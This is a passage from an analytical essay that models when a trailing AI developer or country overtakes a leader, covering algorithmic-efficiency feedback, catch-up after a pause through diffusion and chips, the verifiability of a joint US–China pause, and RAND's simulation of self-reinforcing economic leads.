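Let p be 1.5 and k be 1 per year for both developers. The leader starts with an efficiency A of 2 and the follower with 1. Under the growth law, 1/√A then falls by 0.5 a year. For the leader, 1/√A starts at 0.71 and reaches zero after 17 months, when A becomes infinite. For the follower, it starts at 1 and reaches zero after 24 months.

| Months from the start | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Ratio | Time lag |
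|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7 months |
| 6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 7 months |
| 12 | 23 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7 months |
| 14.4 | 87 | 6.3 | 14 | 7 months |

The follower retraces the leader's path seven months later and never overtakes it, like the second of Kokotajlo's identical cars. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so if both developers train with the same compute, the capability gap between them grows from 4.5 points to 17. A 17-point gap is slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

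### When the follower has a larger k

If the follower has a larger k, its 1/√A falls more steeply than the leader's. The follower overtakes the leader if the two lines cross before the leader's line reaches zero. If the follower's k is twice the leader's, the lines cross after seven months, when both developers have an efficiency of about 5.8. If it is 1.2 times the leader's, the lines would cross after 35 months, but the leader's efficiency becomes infinite after 17.

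The time needed to pass is

time to pass = initial time lag ÷ (k_F/k_L − 1)

where F stands for the follower and L for the leader. A follower with twice the leader's k needs one time lag to pass, and a follower with 1.1 times the leader's k needs ten. This formula holds for every p, but if p is above 1, the follower may run out of time. It passes before the leader's efficiency becomes infinite only if

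k_F/k_L > (A_L/A_F)^(p−1)

In the example, the right-hand side is the square root of 2, or 1.41. A developer's percentage growth rate is k × A^(p−1), so the condition means that the follower must already have the higher percentage growth rate. If the follower's efficiency is still falling further behind the leader's in percentage terms, it will never pass the leader unless k changes.

If p is 1 or less, the leader's efficiency never becomes infinite, and any lasting advantage in k is eventually enough. This table gives the number of months the follower needs to pass, again starting from half the leader's efficiency:

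| | k 1.2 times the leader's | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| p = 1 | 42 | 17 | 8 |
| p = 1.5 | never | 14 | 7 |

Stronger feedback therefore lets a follower with a large advantage overtake sooner, but prevents one with a small advantage from overtaking at all. The speed-up is modest, and it occurs only because a twofold lead amounts to fewer months when both developers grow faster. If the follower's lag in months is held fixed, p does not affect the date of overtaking.

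An exponent of 1.5 is probably too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three areas of AI research and gets a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes p 1.39. It assumes that AI does all the research and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

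On these figures, a follower that starts one doubling behind has a time lag of 5.9 months, and the leader's efficiency becomes infinite after 19 months. To overtake, the follower needs more than 1.31 times the leader's k. With 1.2 times, it never overtakes. With 1.5 times, it overtakes after about a year, when the leader is twelve times as efficient as it was at the start.

The threshold is very sensitive to p. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply a p of about 1.05, at which the same follower would need only 1.04 times the leader's k. At present p may well be below 1, in which case acceleration does not yet give the leader this protection.

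### What gives a developer a larger k

A follower's k depends on its research productivity and its research compute, both relative to the leader's:

k_F/k_L = (δ_F/δ_L) × (C_F/C_L)^λ

A follower with half the leader's research compute needs 1.52 times the leader's research productivity to have the same k if λ is 0.6, and 2.64 times if λ is 1.40. However, λ cannot exceed 1 in Jones's law, and Chan and colleagues warn that fast-growing compute may have inflated the estimated returns to research.

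An AI's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so a follower with half the leader's training compute must become twice as efficient as the leader to match its capability. If p is above 1 and the follower's k is large enough, the follower still overtakes the leader in capability, but later than in efficiency. In the first example, if the follower has twice the leader's k but half its training compute, it passes the leader in efficiency after seven months and in capability after nine.

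If p is below 1, the follower may never overtake the leader in capability, because the ratio of their efficiencies settles at a fixed value. For example, if p is 0.5 and the follower's k is 1.2 times the leader's, the follower ends up 1.44 times as efficient, which is not enough to make up for having half the leader's training compute.

For a follower that starts one doubling behind and has half the leader's compute for both research and training, the research productivity it must exceed, relative to the leader's, is:

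| λ | β | p | To have a larger k | To pass in efficiency | To pass in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.52 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 2.64 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

So a developer with half the compute has to be much better at research, and staying slightly better for a long time is not enough.

A smaller developer may have more research compute than the leader if it uses a larger share of its chips for research. Suppose it has 60% of the leader's chips but uses 80% of them for research, while the leader uses 40%. It then has 1.2 times the leader's research compute and, with a λ of 0.6, 1.12 times the leader's k. If p is 1.1 and the smaller developer starts one doubling behind, it needs 1.07 times the leader's k to overtake, so it eventually does, but only after nearly nine times its initial time lag. On Chan and colleagues'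 figures, it has 1.29 times the leader's k, just short of the 1.31 it needs.

### One discovery or better research

Higher research productivity is a lasting advantage, but a single good discovery raises A once and leaves k unchanged. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), calls such discoveries "compute multipliers". Small ones, worth about 1.2 times the training compute, are frequent. Some are worth about twice the compute, and occasionally a company finds one worth about ten times.

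A follower one doubling behind catches up immediately if it finds a twofold multiplier that the leader does not have. A tenfold multiplier makes it five times as efficient as the leader, and if p is above 1, the follower's new lead then grows. But the multiplier it needs to catch up gets larger over time. In the first example, even a tenfold multiplier is too small after 14 months. Amodei also writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, so the leader will probably find some too, perhaps including the same one.

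### Whether better research can replace chips

All of this assumes that higher productivity can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested that assumption with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff from how far the companies shifted toward compute as it became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, while if it is zero, more of one is useless without more of the other.

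Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. The second replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave an elasticity of about zero. If the first model is right, a follower can compensate for fewer chips with more or better researchers. If the second is right, the follower's speed depends on how many such experiments it can run, and adding AI researchers soon stops helping.

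In the second model, the number of experiments equals research compute divided by the compute for a frontier training run, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small tests. A follower whose researchers can rely on tests half as large could therefore run as many useful experiments on half the chips. Research productivity would then largely be the skill of learning from small tests.

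The second model would also weaken the leader's protection. Whitfill and Wu show that, under this model, algorithmic efficiency could explode with fixed compute only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced, which they consider fairly implausible. If ideas don't become easier to find, p falls below 1 once experiments become the bottleneck, and a follower with any lasting advantage in k eventually passes the leader in efficiency.

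The data are not enough to distinguish between the two models. There are 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. The estimates could be affected if that ratio changed over time, though not if it was constant at a different value.

### Automating research earlier

A developer that automates its research first also gains a larger k, at least until its rival does the same. If efficiency triples each year, a follower one doubling behind is 7.6 months behind. Suppose the follower automates its research and progresses eight times as fast, the median initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, while the leader continues at the old pace. The formula for the time to pass then gives 7.6 ÷ (8 − 1) months, or a little under five weeks.

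That would be very quick, but the leader usually has the better AI and would normally automate first. A follower could automate first only if its AI were better than the leader's at AI research without being better overall. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from the broad capabilities that most customers pay for. A follower that concentrated on the narrow ones might start its self-improvement loop sooner.

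However, the follower's algorithmic efficiency might accelerate while its AI's broad capabilities improve slowly, for example because the developer lacks data for other kinds of work. Its AI would then be better than the leader's at AI research, but not yet more capable overall.

### What a ceiling does to the gap

The examples so far put no limit on efficiency. Now suppose efficiency can rise to at most 100 times the follower's starting level, and growth slows as a developer approaches this ceiling. Multiplying the growth law by (1 − A/100) has this effect.

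With a p of 1.5 and the same k for both, the leader's efficiency rises from twice the follower's to about 7.5 times after 16 months. The leader then slows near the ceiling while the follower is still growing quickly, so the ratio falls to 1.4 after two years and almost exactly 1 after two and a half. A follower with 1.2 times the leader's k does overtake the leader in this version, after three years, but by then both are so close to the ceiling that the difference is too small to measure.

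A shared ceiling therefore does more to help a follower catch up than to help it overtake the leader. Once both developers have equally good algorithms, the one with more training compute has the more capable AI.

A higher ceiling gives the leader a larger temporary advantage. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates, with great uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times as efficient. With that ceiling and the other numbers unchanged, the leader reaches the ceiling after about 17 months and the follower after about 24. The leader's software is far more efficient for around seven months, and then the follower catches up. To stay ahead after that, the leader would have to make its advantage permanent during those months by some means that the growth law does not include.

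Developers may also have different ceilings. Ord's paper for Forethought lists limits that could stop progress well short of the best possible AI, including the available training data, the general approach to algorithms and weaknesses in the AI that started the process. If the leader's approach stops at an efficiency of 50 and the follower's at 100, the follower passes the leader after about 22 months, even with the same k. A smaller developer with a better long-term approach could therefore overtake the leader without ever doing research faster, unless the leader switched to that approach in time.

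### How durable a lead can be

Amodei's remark about turning a temporary lead into a "durable advantage" concerned countries, and he made it while arguing for stricter American controls on chip exports to China. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI. Amodei was unsure this would last, but saw at least a possibility that AI's help in building smarter AI would make the lead durable. He also expected several American companies to have enough chips, so he was not predicting that one of them would pull far ahead of the others.

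The growth law supports this limited claim. A country with fewer chips has a smaller k, so its time lag grows by (1 − k_F/k_L) years every year. Suppose one country has a million chips for AI research and another has 50,000. If λ is 0.6 and their research productivity is the same, the second country falls about ten months further behind each year. This happens at any value of p, so even without self-sustaining acceleration, the lead can last as long as the difference in chips does.

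The dominance doctrine goes further and holds that the quality of a developer's AI is the only limit on its research. In Amadori and colleagues' description, AI might overcome even shortages of compute and energy, perhaps by designing better chips. In the model, this amounts to giving every developer the same k. If p is also above 1, the doctrine is right that the gap in efficiency keeps widening at an increasing rate.

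But the doctrine's claim about small leads fails if developers can have different values of k, because a follower needs only a small advantage in k to overcome a small lead. If p is 1.5 and the leader is 5% more efficient, a follower whose k is 3% larger overtakes it after about 19 months. Rivals' chips and research methods probably vary enough to make a 3% difference in k possible. A tenfold lead is much safer, because the follower would need more than three times the leader's k.

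According to the doctrine, the leader could also stop rival AI programmes by military force. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, think a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first. But they note that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the development of new technology even if AI were superhuman, and that diffusion could help preserve checks on power.

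These delays matter if the leader has only a few months before a follower reaches the same level. A cyberattack might be feasible in seven months, while a new missile defence system would probably take much longer to build. A lead in AI is therefore most likely to become permanent where the leader can act through software alone.

Followers could also combine their resources. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a world in which every country gets the same growth-accelerating AI at the same time. If the United States has 25% of world output, the other countries can outgrow it by trading with one another as a bloc with the remaining 75%. Similarly, if the leading AI developer has 40% of all research compute and the others pool the remaining 60%, the group's k is about 1.28 times the leader's when λ is 0.6. That would overcome a twofold lead if p were 1.1,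 but competing companies would have to share their research closely.

### Who gains from better chips and more factories

The analysis so far holds research compute fixed, but AI could also help increase it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or works with robots to build more chips. Forethought expects the loops to start in that order and then run at the same time. The probabilities in the table are for each loop alone, after full automation and assuming no obstacles such as regulation or war.

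| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement | Who would gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States |
| Chip technology | Many months to introduce new designs and make the chips | 65% | About a millionfold | Also chip suppliers in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
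| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth | Also owners of mines, power plants and factories, including in China and the Gulf states |

An intelligence explosion driven by software alone could concentrate power in one country, or even one company, if it were large enough for the front-runner to pull far ahead. Forethought expects such an explosion to favour whoever has the most chips and starts with the best algorithms.

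If these are two different developers, the overtaking condition gives the extra compute needed to make up for worse algorithms. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, a developer one doubling behind in algorithms needs only about 12% more research compute than the leader to overtake it eventually. On Chan and colleagues' figures, it needs about 21% more. A smaller developer that leads through better algorithms is therefore vulnerable, because a rival with more chips can start well behind and still overtake it.

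The chip loops would change the ranking less directly, because companies that design and make chips can sell them to many developers. If the leader and the follower both get better chips in proportion to what they already have, the ratio of their compute stays the same, and so does the ratio of their k values. Suppliers would change the ranking if they gave scarce chips to one developer first. A government could also change it through export controls or permits for new factories.

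In one of Forethought's scenarios, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient before progress slows, and the chip loops speed up only later. If the slowdown came from a limit that all developers share, followers would have time to reach nearly the same algorithmic efficiency as the leader. A follower could then overtake by buying more chips than the leader or getting the next generation of chips earlier.

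## A follower catching a leader that pauses

The growth law assumes that both developers always work at full speed and learn only from their own research. In practice, followers also copy, and a leader may slow down on purpose. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The usual objection to slowing down is that a rival would keep going and take the lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how long that would take.

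### The proposed pause

Gan tests Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the research group that Daniel Kokotajlo heads. The group's scenario *AI 2040* (2026) is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, which delays superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that both sides can audit. Companies would keep training better models, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, development would stop at about the level of top human experts, and AIs of that level would spend years working out how to make more powerful ones safe. The planners think inspectors could find 98.5% of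 existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the planners give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

If China refused, the United States could still pause alone for a while. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Its reason was that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. In a simple model of diffusion, such copying makes the catch-up time longer than the time lag.

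### Own research and diffusion

In Gan's model the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a to its capability each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap G each month. (This δ is a diffusion rate, not the research productivity in Jones's law.) In the simplest version a is constant, so once the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, then after t months it is

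G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts.

To compare T* with the time lag, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. Both were then advancing at a + δG₀ a month, so the lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing T* by this gives

T*/lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

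Without diffusion the ratio is 1, and it grows as u grows. While the leader is advancing, it keeps producing new things to copy, which the follower needs to keep pace. After the leader pauses, less is left to copy each month, so the follower slows down and has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, the ratio is 2. That requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress when the leader halts. The diffusion rate is then about 13% of the gap a month, and the follower catches up like this:

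| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Follower's speed, compared with its speed at the halt | Share of its progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan inferred the 80% from the two estimates by the AI Futures Project rather than from a measurement, and it is sensitive to both. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lag implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lag implies 58%. If the lag stays at six months but the follower would need only eight months to catch up, the share is about 45%.

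### How slowly a leader can go

A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it advances at a steady pace ν, the gap changes at ν − a − δG per month and moves towards (ν − a)/δ. If ν is at least as large as a, the pace of the follower's own research, the gap never reaches zero. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader reaches its final goal first. The diffusion rate δ doesn't appear in this condition because diffusion helps the follower catch up but shrinks to zero as the gap closes, so it can't take the follower past the leader.

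In the example, the follower's own research runs at about 20% of the leader's old pace. If the leader slows to half its old pace, it therefore stays ahead, but the gap shrinks towards 37% of its former size, and the catch-up time eventually falls from 12 months to less than seven. If the leader slows to a tenth of its old pace, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months.

Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI that helps with research. Capability runs from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where AI beats top human experts at virtually everything. Research becomes ten times as productive between those points. A country's compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute. A leader that puts half its compute into research takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. When the rest of the model is fitted to the six-month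 lag and the 12-month catch-up time, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

At equal capability, the follower's own research in this version is 13.1% as fast as the leader's at full speed. Research speed depends on the square root of compute, so the leader can match that pace with 0.131², or 1.7%, of its normal research compute. Research normally gets half of the leader's compute, so the leader stays ahead for good if it puts about 0.86% of its total compute into research. If it puts in 0.5%, the follower passes it after about 20 months. If it puts in 0.85%, the leader takes 47 months instead of 18 to reach expert level, and the follower catches up just as the leader gets there.

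One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would make American companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. In Gan's model, the American companies still keep their lead comfortably. The catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months, compared with 9.9 months if both sides race at full speed.

Rules that slow the leader mainly towards the end leave it less time to pause before the follower catches up. With a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe, the catch-up time falls as low as 1.5 months. If researchers may use only older models for AI research, it falls to 3.9 months. Under both rules, the follower gets close when AI is already very capable.

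### When the follower has more chips

Gan's follower is very weak by itself, with research equal to what a country could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute if it used that compute as well as the leader does. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, which would give China about 11% of the leader's compute. If China used its chips as productively, its own research would be a third as fast as the leader's, and the leader would have to put 5.6% of its compute into research to be sure of staying ahead. That is slightly more than the 5% in the AI Futures Project's proposal. Parrack still thinks the United States has room to slow down, because more chips let it run more AI researchers and more experiments. The 5.6% threshold is consistent with that, since Gan's leader normally uses half of its compute for research.

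Gan also tried followers with stronger research. Each follower in the table starts six months behind. In the first four rows the followers also start at the same speed, so those with stronger research have weaker diffusion. The last three columns show how long a follower would need to catch a halted leader if the follower started at the beginning of a joint pause, or secretly one or two years into it.

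| Own research, compared with the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.71 (half the leader's compute) | 0% | 6.0 months | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 0% | 4.4 months | 2.4 | 1.2 |

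A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months, even though it copies nothing, because it repeats six months of the leader's work with more chips than the leader had at the time. A follower with half the leader's compute has as many chips as the leader had six months earlier, so it takes exactly six months.

Two companies in the same country are usually more alike than Gan's two countries, so these lower rows are a better guide to what would happen if one company paused alone. On the same assumptions, a company with a quarter of the leader's compute and a six-month lag would catch up in eight months without copying anything. With half the compute and a two-month lag, it would take two and a half months. A leading company could therefore lose first place to a smaller one soon after pausing, even if the smaller one were no better at research and its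 self-improvement loop were no faster.

### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

A one-year pause may be too short to make AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

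If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but each keeps adding chips. A follower that secretly restarts later has the same gap to close and more compute to close it with. In Gan's main case, its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start, but a follower that restarted a year later would pass the leader's frozen level before it was detected.

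A shorter catch-up time also makes cheating more tempting, so the countries have to pay for more monitoring to deter it. Gan chose illustrative values for what each country gains from cooperating and what monitoring costs. With those values and a planned pause of 36 months, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it stays affordable until about month 32. By then, so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. Plan A's pause would be longer, at about five years. The dates depend on Gan's choices, but the catch-up time shrinks whenever the follower's compute grows during the pause.

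Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if the Plan A agreement broke down, countries might start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. At Gan's growth rate, compute takes about 20 months to grow tenfold and 40 months to grow a hundredfold. Under Plan A, if the deal collapsed, the countries would therefore destroy the data centres built since it began, to return to roughly where they were before. In Gan's model, losing those chips would bring the follower's catch-up time back to about 12 months.

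### Passing the leader and still finishing second

A follower that passes a paused leader may not stay ahead. Suppose the two countries agree to a 36-month pause, the follower cheats from the first day, and the leader waits until the end. In Gan's main case, the follower passes the leader's frozen level after 12 months. It then has nobody to copy, so it advances at the slow pace of its own research. By the end of the pause, it is only about a fifth of the way from automated software engineering to top-expert AI, according to Gan's equations.

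The leader restarts with 64 times the compute it had at the beginning. It retakes first place within two months and reaches top-expert AI in month 39.6, less than four months after restarting. The follower finishes second, despite having overtaken the leader and stayed ahead for about two years.

In calculating how long an agreement can last, Gan assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a country can use its better AI before either side reaches expert level. If the only benefit comes from reaching expert level first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating in this example.

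The leader recovers because the follower's own research is weak. A follower with equal compute would reach top-expert AI after about 20 months, long before the pause ended. Gan assumes the leader learns nothing from a follower that has gone ahead. If it did learn from the follower, it could retake the lead even sooner.

### Which numbers are judgments

The lag, the catch-up time and the 18-month takeoff are all estimates from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the square-root law for compute and the tenfold rise in research productivity. The six-month doubling of compute has more support. Gan (2026) cites evidence in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that training compute has doubled about that often since the early 2010s. The 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues used implies a doubling every seven months.

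The length of the takeoff makes little difference to the catch-up time. When Gan doubled the takeoff to 36 months and refitted the model, the catch-up time after a two-year pause rose from 5.7 months to 5.8.

The idea that a follower learns faster when it is further behind has some indirect support. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' scores in different categories before and after they release new models. For each additional point a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next release improved by about 0.48 points more in that category. But developers gained mostly where their own scores were weak, not where a rival was unusually strong. They may have worked hardest on their weak categories, which wouldn't require learning from the leader.

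If diffusion is weaker than Gan assumes, the catch-up time could be longer or shorter, depending on the strength of the follower's own research. If the leader improves its security and cuts diffusion in half while the follower's own research stays the same, the catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. But if diffusion was always weaker than Gan assumes, the follower must have kept pace through stronger research of its own, which doesn't fade as the gap closes. It then catches up in 7.6 months if diffusion supplies 41% of its initial progress instead of 81%, and in six months if there is no diffusion.

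The kind of help a follower gets from the leader therefore matters. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capabilities into those that are homegrown and those that come from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, and espionage. They think distillation deserves special attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to restrict.

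In Gan's equations, though, smuggled chips count towards the follower's own research, because they remain just as useful after the follower has caught up. Cutting the speed of that research by a quarter adds only 1.5 months to the catch-up time, about half as much as halving diffusion does. But it also lowers the pace a slowed leader must keep up to stay ahead, which cutting diffusion does not.

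## RAND's simulation of leads that grow or fade

The growth law and Gan's equations both leave out customers. A leader with better AI can sell more of it, learn from how people use it and spend the income on chips. This might keep a smaller developer behind even if its research is equally good. In a RAND study published in February 2026, Sytsma models these effects for two competing economic blocs. He examines when a head start becomes a "decisive economic advantage", a lead that reinforces itself until nothing the follower does can restore the balance in time.

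### Three gaps and the loops between them

The model tracks a technology gap x (how productive each bloc's methods and AI are), a deployment gap z (how widely each economy uses AI) and a hardware gap h (how much AI each bloc has the chips, data centres and power to run). All three are logarithms of ratios. A gap of zero means parity, and a gap of 0.5 means that the leader has about 1.65 times as much as the follower. Once the head start has ended, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change at the rates

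dx/dt = λx × x + β × z

dz/dt = ρ × x + λz × z

λx is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying and investing, and at −0.14 the gap halves every five years. It is positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh this. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ how much better technology helps it to deploy more. λz is always negative, because the follower gradually adopts AI too.

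In this simplest case the lead fades if

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz − βρ > 0

The first condition is that the two gaps, taken together, tend to shrink on their own. The second is that this shrinkage outweighs the loop in which technology increases deployment and deployment improves technology. If λx and λz are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, the loop's strength is only 0.01, so the lead fades. When both are 0.3, it is 0.09, and the lead grows even though neither gap would grow alone. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. If λx is positive, the second condition fails however weak the self-reinforcement is.

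When hardware is scarce, the loop changes because a bloc learns only from the AI it can run. The leader then has to spend its extra income on hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more and earn more. If μ is the strength of the link from income to hardware and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap fades, the lead grows when βμ > λx(λh + μ). With λx and λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, β has to exceed 0.6. If hardware were plentiful and ρ were 0.6, a β of 0.07 would be enough. Scarcity therefore slows the leader down, but if learning is strong enough, it also keeps the poorer bloc from catching up, because that bloc can't afford enough hardware.

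### What 4,000 runs produced

Sytsma simulated 4,000 combinations of parameters, drawn uniformly and independently from wide ranges. Each run covers 20 years, and the leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Investment responds quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

Some of the ranges have a historical basis. The range for λz comes from the spread of smartphones, and the range for μ runs from about 0.3% of world output a year, today's spending on cloud computing, to 10%, the scale of a wartime effort. Nobody has measured β or ρ for advanced AI, so Sytsma let each take any value from 0 to 1.

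The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome, for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below a hundredfold income gap | Income gap reaches a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

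About a fifth of the runs converged regardless of how long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made the growing leads larger. But a growing lead may still be small. In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive λx. These took about ten years on average, and the fastest took three. Another 80 runs reached the gap through reinvestment in hardware and two through the flywheel alone, with a median time of about 14.5 years across the 82. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap alone, partly because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage, after which reinvestment takes over.

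Sytsma then let the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest package of measures, which restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, disrupts its supply chains and slows its research, prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcement, but in only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. A milder package, which limits the leader's sales in other countries, prevented the gap in 19% of the runs without self-reinforcement and less than 1% of those with it.

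### How much the assumptions decide

The simulation draws λx from −0.30 to 0.50. The value is positive in 62.5% of draws, which makes the technology gap self-reinforcing, so those runs diverge by construction. At most 37.5% of runs could have converged, and more than half of those did.

The overall frequency of extreme leads is therefore weak evidence of how likely they are in the real world. Comparing the runs with a positive λx to the rest is more informative. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 78% of that number reached a hundredfold gap. Among the other 1,500 or so, about 5% did. If only a quarter of draws had assumed self-reinforcement, with λx spread over the same positive values, the overall share would have fallen from 51% to about 24%.

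The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. It starts from Forethought's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumed that only the leader automates its research and that this makes its software progress four times as fast, adding 4.2 a year to the growth rate. Sytsma also assumed that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower copies the leader. Multiplying 4.2 by a half and then by a quarter gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down.

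But 0.53 is how much the gap widens in a year, while λx multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The calculation also covers only the period before the follower automates its own research, while the simulation holds λx constant for 20 years.

The growth law gives another way to estimate λx. For two developers with the same k and a small gap in algorithmic efficiency, λx is roughly (p − 1) times their yearly growth rate, minus the rate at which diffusion closes the gap. If efficiency triples each year, the growth rate is ln 3, or about 1.1. Without diffusion, a p of 0.9 then gives a λx of −0.11, and Chan and colleagues' p of 1.39 gives 0.43. Both values of λx are within RAND's range.

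If diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, as in Gan's main case, λx falls by about 1.3. This puts it far below −0.30, a limit that Sytsma based on how quickly older research loses its value. But if automation made progress eight times as fast and diffusion did not speed up, any p above about 1.15 would make λx positive again. So a range meant for whole economies is probably too narrow at both ends for AI developers.

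The result about late action depends on a similar choice. Even the strongest package lowers λx by only 0.06, so if λx starts at 0.30, the gap still reinforces itself afterwards. The simulation therefore supports the claim that weak measures fail when self-reinforcement is strong, but it doesn't show that a follower has no stronger measures. A small company also couldn't impose export controls on its rival, so it would have to improve its own research or find more chips.

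Sytsma also keeps the rate of catch-up the same at every distance, and notes that this matters for the largest gaps. If catch-up became stronger as the follower fell further behind, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large size. For example, if λx is 0.25 at parity and falls by 0.05 for each unit of gap, then, ignoring the other loops, the gap stops growing at 5, when the leader's technology is about 150 times as good. The follower would still be hopelessly behind, but a limit is easier to believe than a gap that grows forever.

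### Deployment and reinvestment at AI companies

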